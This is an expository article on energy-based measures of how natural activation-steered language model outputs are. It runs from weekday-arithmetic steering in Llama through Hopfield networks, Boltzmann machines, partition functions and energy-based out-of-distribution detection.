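# Energy-based measures of how natural a language model's steered outputs are

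## What does it mean for a steered output to be natural?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by changing the numbers inside the model while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Researchers use it both to control models and to study how they work. But a steered model can produce kinds of output it would never produce on its own. Energy-based measures are meant to quantify how natural a steered output is. They use an energy function, which assigns low numbers to plausible states of a system and high numbers to implausible ones, so a steered output with low energy should still look like the model's ordinary output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such measure, and its main example is a question about the days of the week.

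### From a question to a distribution over answers

When a user asks Llama 3.1 8B "What day is four days after Monday?", a fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Llama 3.1 8B is an openly available language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. It looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token and passes these vectors through 32 layers. At every token position, each layer computes a correction from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the vector at that position. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

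After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The resulting probabilities are the next-token distribution. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

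Weekday sums of this sort come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), who found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the seven days in calendar order around a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues use 49 such questions, with seven starting days and steps of one to seven days, and phrase them so that the next token is the answer. They then reduce the next-token distribution to eight probabilities, one for each day, summed over its various spellings, and one for everything else, called "other". Each possible set of eight probabilities is a point in what they call behaviour space. Llama's ordinary answers follow a recognisable pattern, with most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on the days next to it.

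Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how the same model computes the answer. Information about the starting day and the number of days to add reaches the final token position in the middle layers. Around layer 18, a small group of neurons adds the two as ordinary base-ten numbers, and later layers convert the sum back into a day. By layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues intervene, the model has largely computed its answer.

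### Moving the answer from Monday to Thursday

Steering means changing an activation partway through the run and letting the remaining layers continue from the changed value. The common recipe adds a vector. As Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe it, the experimenter collects activations at the final token of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, scaled to the desired strength, then goes onto the activation of a new prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the activation outright, but the two procedures are close relatives. If h₀ is the average activation for one answer and h₁ the average for another, the straight path between them is

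h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁ = h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), with t running from 0 to 1,

and moving along it amounts to adding a growing share of the difference between the averages.

Let h₀ be the average activation over the seven questions whose answer is Monday (one day after Sunday, two days after Saturday and so on), and h₁ the average over the seven whose answer is Thursday. The experimenter asks the model what day is four days after Monday, replaces the activation at the last token in layer 28 with h(t), and records the next-token distribution. Instead of the correct answer, Friday, the model should answer Monday at t = 0 and Thursday at t = 1. (The Monday in the question is unrelated to the Monday at t = 0.) Repeating the experiment for fifty values of t gives a trajectory of fifty distributions.

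When a model is steered from Monday to Thursday, probability may shift through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. It may also shift from Monday to Thursday while the probabilities of the days between hardly rise, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". They report the ordered shift when the activation follows a curve fitted through the average activations for all seven days, and teleportation when it follows a straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account by the same team at the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that the model may predict tokens that are not weekdays when the activation follows the straight line.

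This is less surprising given the geometry. On an idealised ring of seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday lies only 0.22 radii from the centre. Its distances to the seven days all fall between about 0.8 and 1.2 radii, so it isn't close to any particular day.

The orderly passage also depends on the layer. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same model around the same kind of curve, and the output changed fairly smoothly when they did this at layer 28. At layer 2, where they changed the activation of the weekday named in the prompt, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The model does little computation between layer 28 and the logits, so a smooth change at layer 28 may pass straight through to the output.

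### Natural compared with what?

Wurgaft and colleagues consider a steered output natural to the extent that it resembles the outputs the model produces without intervention. They compare it with the model's outputs across the whole task, not just its output for the same question. For example, the unsteered model should favour Friday when asked what day is four days after Monday. A steered distribution that peaks on Thursday, with a little probability on Wednesday and Friday, differs from that output but still counts as natural, because the model gives much the same distribution for three days after Monday. An even split between Monday and Thursday presumably resembles none of the model's outputs for the task's 49 questions, so it would count as less natural.

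Thursday is also the wrong answer, so a natural output need not be a true one. Unsteered models make mistakes too, and those mistakes are natural outputs. Feucht and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 3.1 8B answers 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly when the step is no longer than one full cycle. Most of its errors occur where the count wraps round to the start of the cycle. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 86% for a Llama model, 77% for a Qwen model and 59% for a Mistral model on weekday sums that are worded differently.

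A natural output can still be a bad one. If a model insults its users without steering, insults are natural for it, and steering that made it polite might well score as unnatural. Naturalness also differs from fluency, which is how a text reads to a person. Suppose a model assigns half its probability to Monday and half to Thursday. Every sample is the name of a day, so a reader who sees only a sampled answer would notice nothing odd, even though the distribution is odd.

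A prompt can make an output natural even if it would be unlikely in the training data. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long list of these nouns in the order of a random walk across the grid. With enough of the list in its prompt, the model predicts nouns that are neighbours on the grid, although the nouns don't follow this pattern in ordinary text. The model makes these predictions without steering, so they are natural for that prompt.

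Whether a steered output counts as natural depends on which unsteered outputs it is compared with. When Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to twenty days to a weekday, its answers became less certain as the number of days grew. A steered output that spreads probability over several weekdays might therefore look strange compared with the answers to small sums but ordinary compared with the answers to large ones.

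It is harder to judge whether outputs between two neighbouring days are natural. According to Goodfire, the ordinary outputs form seven clusters, one per day, and the curve that joins them is an interpolation. Gupta and colleagues looked for activations that fall between neighbouring days. They tried sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and found that growing uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, while it stayed in line with one of the two days. They also examined 32,799 short web excerpts ending in a weekday, and still found seven separate clusters after removing the shift that each context applies equally to all seven days. These measurements are of activations, and at token positions other than the one where the model answers a weekday sum, so they don't establish how the output distributions behave. They are still a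 reason not to assume that a smooth path between days is a natural one.

### Why researchers care

Researchers often study the inner workings of neural networks by changing an activation and using the effect on the output to infer what the activation encodes. This inference assumes that the model could realistically be in the altered state. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common intervention methods and found that each produced activations that diverged from the natural ones. In their simplest example, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both natural points, gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its centre.

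Such a divergence may do no harm. If the next operation multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the added part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the result is unchanged. In the cases that Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", the altered activation activates pathways that natural inputs do not. The model may then give exactly the output the experimenter expected, but through pathways it does not normally use, so the experiment appears to confirm a false account of how the model works. Whether a given divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experimenter wants to make.

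For people who steer models for practical purposes, the more immediate problem is that strong steering can wreck the output. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that beyond a certain strength, the text becomes much more repetitive and its perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, token by token) rises sharply. The paper attributes this decline to activations drifting away from natural ones. In an example from *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model steered towards the vocabulary of scientific testing produced a loop about "the determination of the method for the determination of the method".

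Naturalness also matters for safety. Researchers have used steering to switch off a model's refusals, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) warn in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that this does not show a user could do the same with a prompt. They prove, under assumptions they consider realistic, that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. An exact match is a very strict standard, however. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and even a tiny random nudge will miss them all. A useful notion of naturalness therefore has to allow for degrees of resemblance, which an energy can provide.

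### Three things that can have an energy

The simplest thing to judge as natural or unnatural is a text. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The negative natural logarithm of this product is the text's surprisal in nats. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.8 and "Thursday" 0.05. Then "Friday" has a surprisal of about 0.2 nats and "Thursday" about 3. Computing these values doesn't require building anything beyond the model itself.

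The model assigns probabilities to days, but not to next-token distributions over days, which are treated here as points in behaviour space. For a given prompt, the unsteered model always computes the same distribution, apart from rounding. To call one distribution more probable than another, a researcher must choose a collection of prompts and estimate how densely the resulting outputs fill each region of behaviour space. Wurgaft and colleagues use distance from a curve fitted through the average outputs as a stand-in for this estimate.

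Activations lack a built-in probability for the same reason. To learn which activations are typical, Luo and colleagues had to train a separate model on one billion of them, recorded while a Llama model processed web text. What counts as typical then depends on the separate model and on the text used.

Scores for these three objects can disagree even in the weekday example. The steered distribution that peaks on Thursday is close to distributions the model produces without steering, so its energy in behaviour space is low. But the text "Thursday" has a surprisal of 3 nats as an answer to this question, under the unsteered probabilities assumed above. Activations and outputs can also differ in how natural they are. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones. If so,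 a very unnatural activation at one layer could still lead to an ordinary answer.

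## How did energy come to stand for improbability?

A ball in a bowl rolls downhill until friction stops it at the bottom, where its potential energy is lowest. The energy functions now used to score steered outputs go back to a model of memory built on the same idea. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a physical system that could complete a memory from a fragment. In his example, an ideal memory would return the whole reference for a physics article by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier when given only "& Wannier, (1941)", even if "Wannier" were misspelled "Vannier". If each memory is a stable state of the system, then a system started near one of them will settle into it.

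### Hopfield's network

Hopfield's network consists of units that are either on or off, with connections of various strengths between them. At random moments, a unit adds up the signals it receives from the others, then switches on if the total is above a threshold and off if it is below. Hopfield wrote the two states as 1 and 0. Later accounts often write them as +1 and −1, as Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, do. With all thresholds at zero, the energy of a state s is then

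E(s) = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, summed over all i ≠ j,

where w_ij is the strength of the connection between units i and j, which is the same in both directions. The sum counts every pair twice, and the factor ½ corrects for this. A pair lowers the energy if its connection is positive and the two units agree, or if its connection is negative and they disagree.

An update to a single unit never raises this energy. The terms that contain s_i sum to −s_i h_i, where h_i = Σ w_ij s_j is the total signal reaching unit i, and the remaining terms stay the same when only unit i changes. The update gives s_i the same sign as h_i, or leaves it alone if h_i is zero. These terms then sum to −|h_i|, their lowest possible value. The energy therefore falls by 2|h_i| if the unit flips and otherwise stays the same. A network of N units has only 2^N states, so the flips must eventually stop. They stop at a local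 minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower.

To store a pattern p, the experimenter sets w_ij = p_i p_j. With four units and the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), each of the six pairs contributes −1, so the stored pattern has energy −6. If the first unit has the wrong value, the three pairs that include it contribute +1 each and the other three still contribute −1 each, so the energy is 0. When the first unit next updates, the signals from the other three add up to +3, so it switches back to +1 and the energy returns to −6. If another unit updates first, it keeps its value because two of its three incoming signals support it.

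The negated pattern (−1, +1, −1, +1) also has energy −6, although nobody stored it. Flipping every unit leaves each product s_i s_j unchanged, so a pattern and its opposite always have the same energy. A network stores several patterns by adding up their weights, which can create other unintended minima. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its negation, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". The rest ended very close to a stored pattern. He estimated that recall fails badly once the number of patterns exceeds about 0.15 times the number of units. An energy function built from examples can therefore also be low where there are no examples, and an energy-based test of naturalness may have the same fault.

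Hopfield was already interested in telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. When he raised the threshold of every unit, inputs that resembled no stored pattern tended to leave the network with all units off, which he interpreted as recognition that the input was unfamiliar. This test depends on the network's final state, whereas a modern energy score depends on the energy of the input itself.

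Hopfield used energy to show that the network would settle, not to measure how probable its states were. The units update in a random order, but each follows a fixed rule, so once the four-unit network reaches its stored pattern, it stays there. It would do so whether a one-unit error had an energy 6 higher or 0.001 higher, so the size of the gap does not affect how often either state occurs.

### Boltzmann machines

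Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, adapted Hopfield's network to interpret images. Each unit represented a hypothesis about part of the image, and each connection represented how strongly two hypotheses supported or contradicted each other. The energy measured how badly a combination of hypotheses fitted the image and each other, so the most plausible interpretation had the lowest energy.

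Hopfield's update rule leads to a nearby local minimum. That suits a memory, as Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, observed, because the local minima are the stored items. But someone looking for the best interpretation of an image wants the lowest minimum of all. Hinton and Sejnowski therefore let the network move uphill occasionally, by adapting a method that physicists had introduced in 1953 to simulate matter at a given temperature. A unit now switches on with probability

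P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T)),

where ΔE is the energy with the unit off minus the energy with it on, and T is a number called the temperature. At temperatures close to zero this is Hopfield's rule again, and at very high temperatures it is close to a coin flip.

In the four-unit example, correcting the wrong unit lowers the energy by 6. At T = 2, the unit takes its correct value with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. By the same rule, a unit in the correct pattern takes the wrong value about 5% of the time when it updates. The network therefore never settles for good. If it runs for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state depends only on the energy of that state:

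p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states.

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, which is why these networks are called Boltzmann machines. The sum Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula's origin can be seen by comparing two states a and b that differ in one unit. Once the network has picked that unit for an update, the rule makes a move from a to b exp((E(a) − E(b))/T) times as likely as a move from b to a. The moves in the two directions balance if b is that many times as common as a, as it is under the formula.

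The four-unit network is small enough to list all its states. At T = 2, Z is about 50.4.

| State | Number of states | Energy | Probability of each | Probability of all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern or its negation | 2 | −6 | 39.9% | 79.7% |
| One unit away from either | 8 | 0 | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Two units away from both | 6 | +2 | 0.7% | 4.4% |

The stored pattern is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the same pattern with one error. Hopfield's gap of 6 now determines how much more often one state occurs than the other, but only at a given temperature. At T = 6 the factor drops to e, or about 2.7. The stored pattern and its negation are still the two most probable states, but the network is in one of them only 31% of the time, so it is usually above its lowest possible energy. It spends 45% of its time in the eight states that differ from one of those two by a single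 unit, because there are more of them.

### What the partition function hides

Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula gives log p(s) = −E(s)/T − log Z. Solving for the energy gives

E(s) = −T log p(s) − T log Z.

The last term is the same for every state, so at T = 1 energy is the negative log-probability plus a constant. In this sense, energy stands for improbability. In the four-unit network at T = 2, the constant is −2 log 50.4, or about −7.84. For the stored pattern, the probability term is −2 log 0.399, or about 1.84, and adding the constant gives the pattern's energy, −6. For continuous states, such as activations, an integral replaces the sum and p is a density, whose value also depends on the choice of coordinates.

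The partition function is usually the obstacle to turning an energy into a probability. For four units it has 16 terms, but for 100 units it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ different texts of ten tokens. Comparisons don't need the partition function, because it cancels:

p(a)/p(b) = exp(−(E(a) − E(b))/T).

This makes energy useful for scoring steered outputs, because a researcher can calculate how many times more probable one output is than another without knowing the probability of either.

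The cancellation works only if both states share the same partition function. Suppose one model has two states, both with energy 3, and another has two states with energies 3 and 0. At T = 1, a state with energy 3 has a probability of 50% in the first model and about 5% in the second. Adding 100 to every energy in the second model would not change any of its probabilities. An energy of 3 therefore doesn't show how probable a state is on its own, and scores from two separately built energy functions are not comparable without calibration. Adding a constant doesn't change the differences between energies, but those differences depend on the temperature, so they aren't comparable across models that use different scales.

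Recent papers sometimes write the relation as E ∝ −log p, which leaves out an additive constant. Read literally, the formula makes energy a fixed multiple of the negative log-probability, so a state with energy 0 would be certain. In the four-unit network, however, a one-unit error has energy 0 and a probability of only 2%, and the stored pattern, with its negative energy, would need a probability greater than one. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2025), which uses energies to define distances between images, is more careful. It calls energy an "affine rescaling" of the negative log-likelihood, which allows for both a multiplier and an added constant. Writing p ∝ exp(−E) at T = 1 is also correct, because the missing term there is a constant factor, 1/Z.

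If the scores are energies in the probabilistic sense, only their differences carry information, so comparing them as percentages is misleading. For example, when one steering method produces outputs with energy 2 and another produces outputs with energy 4, that doesn't make the first twice as natural. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the ratio becomes 12 to 14.

### Energies that are not probabilities

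Some researchers used energies without turning them into probabilities. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, define energy as a measure of how badly an answer Y fits an input X. A robot choosing between steering left, steering right and going straight needs an energy function that gives the right choice the lowest energy, but it doesn't matter how much higher the other energies are. Normalising the energies takes a lot of computation and doesn't change which choice is best, so LeCun and colleagues recommend avoiding it when the task doesn't require it. Normalising can also be impossible, because on an infinite space the integral that defines Z may be infinite, and then no probability distribution corresponds to the energy.

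LeCun and colleagues distinguish several tasks that require different things of a model's energies. Ranking two answers requires only that their energies be in the right order. Detecting faces requires energies that rise as an image looks less like a face, so that a single threshold can separate faces from everything else. The energies have to be calibrated only when someone needs the probabilities themselves, for instance to combine the output with that of another system. They argue that the only consistent way to calibrate energies is to turn them into a normalised distribution, and that the quality of the resulting probabilities still depends on how well the energies were estimated.

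A score for steered outputs can be used to rank two steering methods or to detect whether a particular output is natural. Neither use requires the energy to be a log-probability, but calling a high-energy output improbable, or saying by what factor, does. Suppose three outputs have energies 0, 1 and 3. Cubing the energies gives 0, 1 and 27, which preserves their order. But at T = 1, cubing makes the third output e²⁷ (about 500 billion) times less probable than the first, instead of e³ (about 20) times. A ranking that looks right is therefore weak evidence that an energy measures improbability.

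Energies may also not be comparable across inputs. When a model only has to choose an answer to a given input X, adding the same number to every answer's energy doesn't change the choice, and that number can be different for each X. The partition function over the answers, Z(X), changes with it. Energies that rank the answers to each question perfectly may therefore be useless for comparing the naturalness of answers to different questions.

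### Learning an energy from examples

Hopfield could calculate the weights for his patterns directly, but no one can write down the energy of a photograph or a sentence by hand. Researchers instead adjust the parameters of an energy function until it fits a collection of examples. Lowering the energy of the examples isn't enough, because a model could lower the energy of everything by the same amount and leave all the probabilities unchanged. Contrastive training therefore also raises the energy of samples that the model itself generates. At T = 1, if θ is a parameter and x an example, the log-probability of x changes with θ at the rate

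∂log p(x)/∂θ = (average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over samples x′ from the model) − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

The average comes from differentiating log Z. Changing θ in the direction that increases log p(x) lowers the energy of the example relative to that of the model's own samples. Over the whole collection, the two terms cancel once the samples match the examples in the relevant respects. To apply this rule to a Boltzmann machine, Ackley and colleagues measure how often two units are on together, both when the examples set the visible units and when the network runs freely. They then strengthen or weaken the connection between the two units in proportion to the difference.

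Drawing samples from the model is the hard part. A common method starts from random noise and repeatedly moves it toward lower energy, adding a little noise at each step. With a limited number of steps, the samples don't quite follow the model's distribution, so the training signal is slightly wrong. Song and Kingma's tutorial *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) covers this problem. Some methods avoid this sampling. Score matching fits the slope of log p with respect to x, which doesn't involve Z because Z doesn't depend on x. Noise-contrastive estimation trains the model to tell real examples from artificial noise. Dai and Du argue that these and several other methods share the same contrastive structure.

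A steered output may lie far from the training examples, so the energy needs to be meaningful there too. Bethune and colleagues argue that contrastive training with noisy downhill sampling encourages meaningful energies across the whole space, because the samples pass through regions far from the data. They consider this an advantage over normalizing flows, which are models that can calculate probabilities exactly but often do poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Their argument is plausible for regions the samples visit, but contrastive training cannot directly correct a low energy in a region that neither the examples nor the samples reach.

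### The energy inside a classifier

An ordinary image classifier also contains something that can serve as an energy. Like a language model, it applies the softmax function to its logits, one for each class, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect on the probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, put this unused freedom to work. If f(x)[y] is the logit of class y for image x, they define

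E(x, y) = −f(x)[y] and E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y]), summed over the classes y.

The energy of an image is a soft minimum of its energies under each class, so it is low if at least one class has a high logit. An image therefore counts as plausible if it is plausible as a dog, a truck, or any other class the classifier can assign.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives one image the logits 2 and 0 and another the logits 12 and 10. It gives each image an 88% probability of belonging to the first class. But their energies are about −2.1 and −12.1, so in the new reading the second image is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first. The unknown partition function cancels in the probability of a class given an image, which leaves the usual softmax.

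Standard training gives no reason to believe the factor of 22,000, because it rewards the classifier only for the right class probabilities, which are the same for both images. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the classifier in the usual way while also using contrastive training on E(x). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their model classified 92.9% of the images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. It could also generate new images.

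They then tested whether the energy could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from other images, which is close to the task of a naturalness score. They measured the chance that a CIFAR-10 image receives a better score than an image from another collection, so guessing would give 0.5. The energy scored 0.67 against photographs of house numbers, 0.75 against celebrity faces and 0.65 against interpolations between CIFAR-10 images. The model's confidence in its most probable class scored higher in each case, at 0.89, 0.79 and 0.75. Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.05 against house numbers because it almost always assigned them a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 images.

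Grathwohl and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the difference between the density at a point and the probability of the region around it. A very small region can have a high density yet almost never produce a sample. The four-unit network at T = 6 shows the same effect, since it spends most of its time outside its most probable states. Grathwohl and colleagues also tried scoring an image by the steepness of the log-density around it, reasoning that a high but isolated peak has steep sides. For energy-based models, this worked much better than the energy itself. Low energy therefore does not guarantee that an input is ordinary, even when the model was trained to represent probabilities.

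### Energies for language

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models count as energy-based. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) distinguishes energy-based models by their lack of normalisation. That would exclude ordinary language models, which predict one token at a time and are normalised at every step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) treats ordinary language models as a special case of energy-based models, as do Dai and Du.

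Work on energies for language has often started from an ordinary language model and added a term that scores the whole text. Parshakova and colleagues multiply the probability r(x) that a standard model gives a sequence by exp(λ·φ(x)), where φ(x) lists features of the sequence and λ holds their learned weights. The energy is then −log r(x) − λ·φ(x). They tested this on random strings of 30 binary digits that all contained the same shorter string. A standard model trained on only 500 examples rarely reproduced the shorter string. They then fitted the energy and trained a second standard model to imitate it. The second model produced the shorter string about 280 times as often as the first, on average. With 20,000 examples, the standard model learned the pattern by itself and the difference disappeared. The features included the presence of the shorter string, which gave the energy a considerable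 advantage.

By 2026, Dai and Du were applying the same idea to the extra computation language models do on hard questions. In many of these systems, a language model proposes answers and a verifier, which may be another model, scores them. Dai and Du treat the scores as energies, so picking the best of several answers, searching through partial solutions and revising a draft are all ways to look for a low-energy answer. Fine-tuning the language model on the verifier's scores fits the combined energy in advance, so the extra computation happens during training instead of for every question. They also point out that adding two energies multiplies the unnormalised probabilities, so separately trained models can be combined without retraining. How well this works depends on whether the energies have compatible scales, the problem LeCun and colleagues raised twenty years earlier.

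In a combined energy of this kind, an output with low energy is not necessarily natural. Suppose a model gets a weekday sum wrong, giving Thursday a probability of 0.8 and the correct answer, Friday, 0.05. A verifier that adds 4 nats to the energy of Thursday makes Friday about 3.4 times as probable as Thursday under the combined energy. Friday has the lower energy because it is correct, although the model alone would rarely produce it.

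## Does a language model's own probability show how natural a text is?

An ordinary language model already defines an energy over texts, without a verifier or any further training. The energy is the text's total surprisal:

E(x) = Σ −log p(x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_(t−1)), summed over the tokens x_t of the text.

Suppose the unsteered model answers a weekday question with "Friday" with probability 0.8, then a full stop with probability 0.9, then the token that ends the text with probability 0.95. The energy of this answer is 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.38 nats, and its probability is exp(−0.38), or 68%.

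Long texts have high energies because they contain many tokens, so researchers often report perplexity instead. The usual formula, as in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which gives exp(0.38/3) ≈ 1.13 for the answer above. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity doesn't rank texts of different lengths by probability. Ten tokens at a perplexity of 5 have an energy of 16 nats, while a hundred tokens at a perplexity of 4 have an energy of 139 nats, so the shorter text is far more probable despite its higher perplexity.

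### An energy with no unknown constant

The partition function Z, which is hard to compute for most energies, equals one here. The probabilities of everything that can follow "Friday" add up to one, so all the texts that begin with "Friday" have a combined probability of 0.8, the probability of "Friday" itself. The same holds for every other first token, and the probabilities of the first tokens also add up to one. Normalising each step therefore normalises the whole distribution, as Parshakova and colleagues note. With Z = 1, log Z is zero and the energy is exactly the negative log-probability.

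This argument assumes that texts end. If the probability of stopping were 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half the total probability would belong to texts that never end. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by fixing a maximum length at which the model must stop.

Because log Z is zero after every prompt, energies for different prompts are on the same scale, and 3 nats always means a probability of about 5%. But equally probable texts can differ in how natural they are. An answer with an energy of 3 nats is unusual for a question about the weekday whose ordinary answer has an energy of 0.4 nats, while a poem with an energy of 3 nats would be suspiciously predictable.

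### Next-token models as energy-based models

Blondel and colleagues also show that every next-token model of this kind corresponds to an energy-based model of whole responses, and the reverse. They work with a score R, which is a negative energy, so the probability of a response is proportional to exp(R). The score of a response is a sum of scores r, one for each token. To turn these into next-token logits q, they use the rule

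q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y), where V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, j)), summed over all tokens j.

Here s is the text so far and y is a possible next token. The log-sum-exp V combines the scores of everything that could follow. The token that ends the text has no V term, because nothing follows it.

Suppose a model can reply "Yes", with a total score of 1, or "No" followed by any of four explanations, each with a total score of 0. The unnormalised probabilities are e ≈ 2.72 for the "Yes" reply and 1 for each "No" reply, so their sum Z is 6.72. The "Yes" reply has a probability of 40% and each "No" reply 15%. In the next-token version, the logit is 1 for "Yes" and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for "No", and the softmax gives the same totals, 40% for "Yes" and 60% for "No". "No" has the higher logit because it can continue in more ways, although the single most probable reply is "Yes".

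The rule is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. As Dai and Du explain, the soft equation uses a log-sum-exp over actions where the standard one uses a maximum. With a maximum, "No" would have a logit of 0 and "Yes" would have a higher one.

The work of converting logits into scores grows linearly with the length of the text, but converting scores into logits requires a sum over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Blondel and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training avoids this sum because its optimum is already the matching energy-based model. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function and that training finds the minimum. They checked the result on tiny models for which they could compute Z exactly, and the two kinds of model reached the same loss along very similar curves. For imperfect logits,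 they bound the divergence between the two distributions by 2T times the largest logit error, where T is the maximum length. At T = 100, an error of 0.05 allows a divergence of up to 10 nats, so the guarantee is weak for long texts.

The result settles most of the dispute over whether language models count as energy-based. It doesn't make energy a better measure of naturalness than probability, because under the correspondence the energy of a response is its surprisal plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

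The same framework does clarify what a chat model's surprisal measures. Developers commonly train such a model to get a high reward while staying close to a reference model. Blondel and colleagues point out that the optimal distribution is p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)·exp(R(y)), where R is now the reward. Its energy is the reference model's surprisal minus the reward, up to a constant. Two replies that are equally likely under the reference model can therefore have different surprisals under the chat model because their rewards differ. That difference is appropriate if naturalness means resemblance to the chat model's own outputs, but the reference model's surprisal is a better measure of resemblance to human text.

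Some decoding methods add terms to the energy without retraining the model. Kumar and colleagues (2022) combine a text's surprisal with penalties for violating constraints, such as a required sentiment or keyword. Their method starts from a complete draft and repeatedly moves its token representations towards lower total energy, adding noise at each step, so a constraint on the end of the text can influence its beginning. Residual energy-based models instead learn the added term, as Parshakova and colleagues did. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) describes these models.

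### The constant that training leaves free

Researchers can also calculate the energy that Grathwohl and colleagues defined for classifiers, −log Σ exp(logit), at every token position of a language model. As with a classifier, ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. If someone added 10 to all of Llama's logits whenever the prompt contained "Monday", the probability of every text would stay the same, but this energy would fall by 10 after those prompts.

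Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) nevertheless used this energy to spot images unlike the training data, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Unlike Grathwohl and colleagues, they applied it to classifiers with only ordinary training. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, were much easier to tell apart.

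Their explanation is that training lowers the energy of familiar images. A small calculation supports part of it. If two classes start with logits (0, 0), and one gradient step raises the correct logit by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, the energy falls from −0.69 to −0.81, although the average logit stays the same. Training that makes a classifier more confident on familiar images can lower their energy as a side effect, without making the energy a log-density. How low the energy goes, and what happens to unfamiliar images, depends on where the logits started and how the network's weights link one input to another.

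The energy had mixed results as a detector of unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly accepted 33% of unfamiliar images on average across six collections, compared with 51% for the top-class probability. The chance that a familiar image scores better than an unfamiliar one rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell for house numbers and textures. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier with penalties that pushed the energy of familiar images below one level and the energy of a large set of other images above a second, which reduced the rate of wrong acceptances to 3.3%. This training does fix the constant, but it requires examples of unfamiliar images. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) traces further weaknesses to the classifier's last layer. Some changes to an input's internal features have no effect on the logits, so an unfamiliar input that differs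 from a familiar one only in those features has the same energy.

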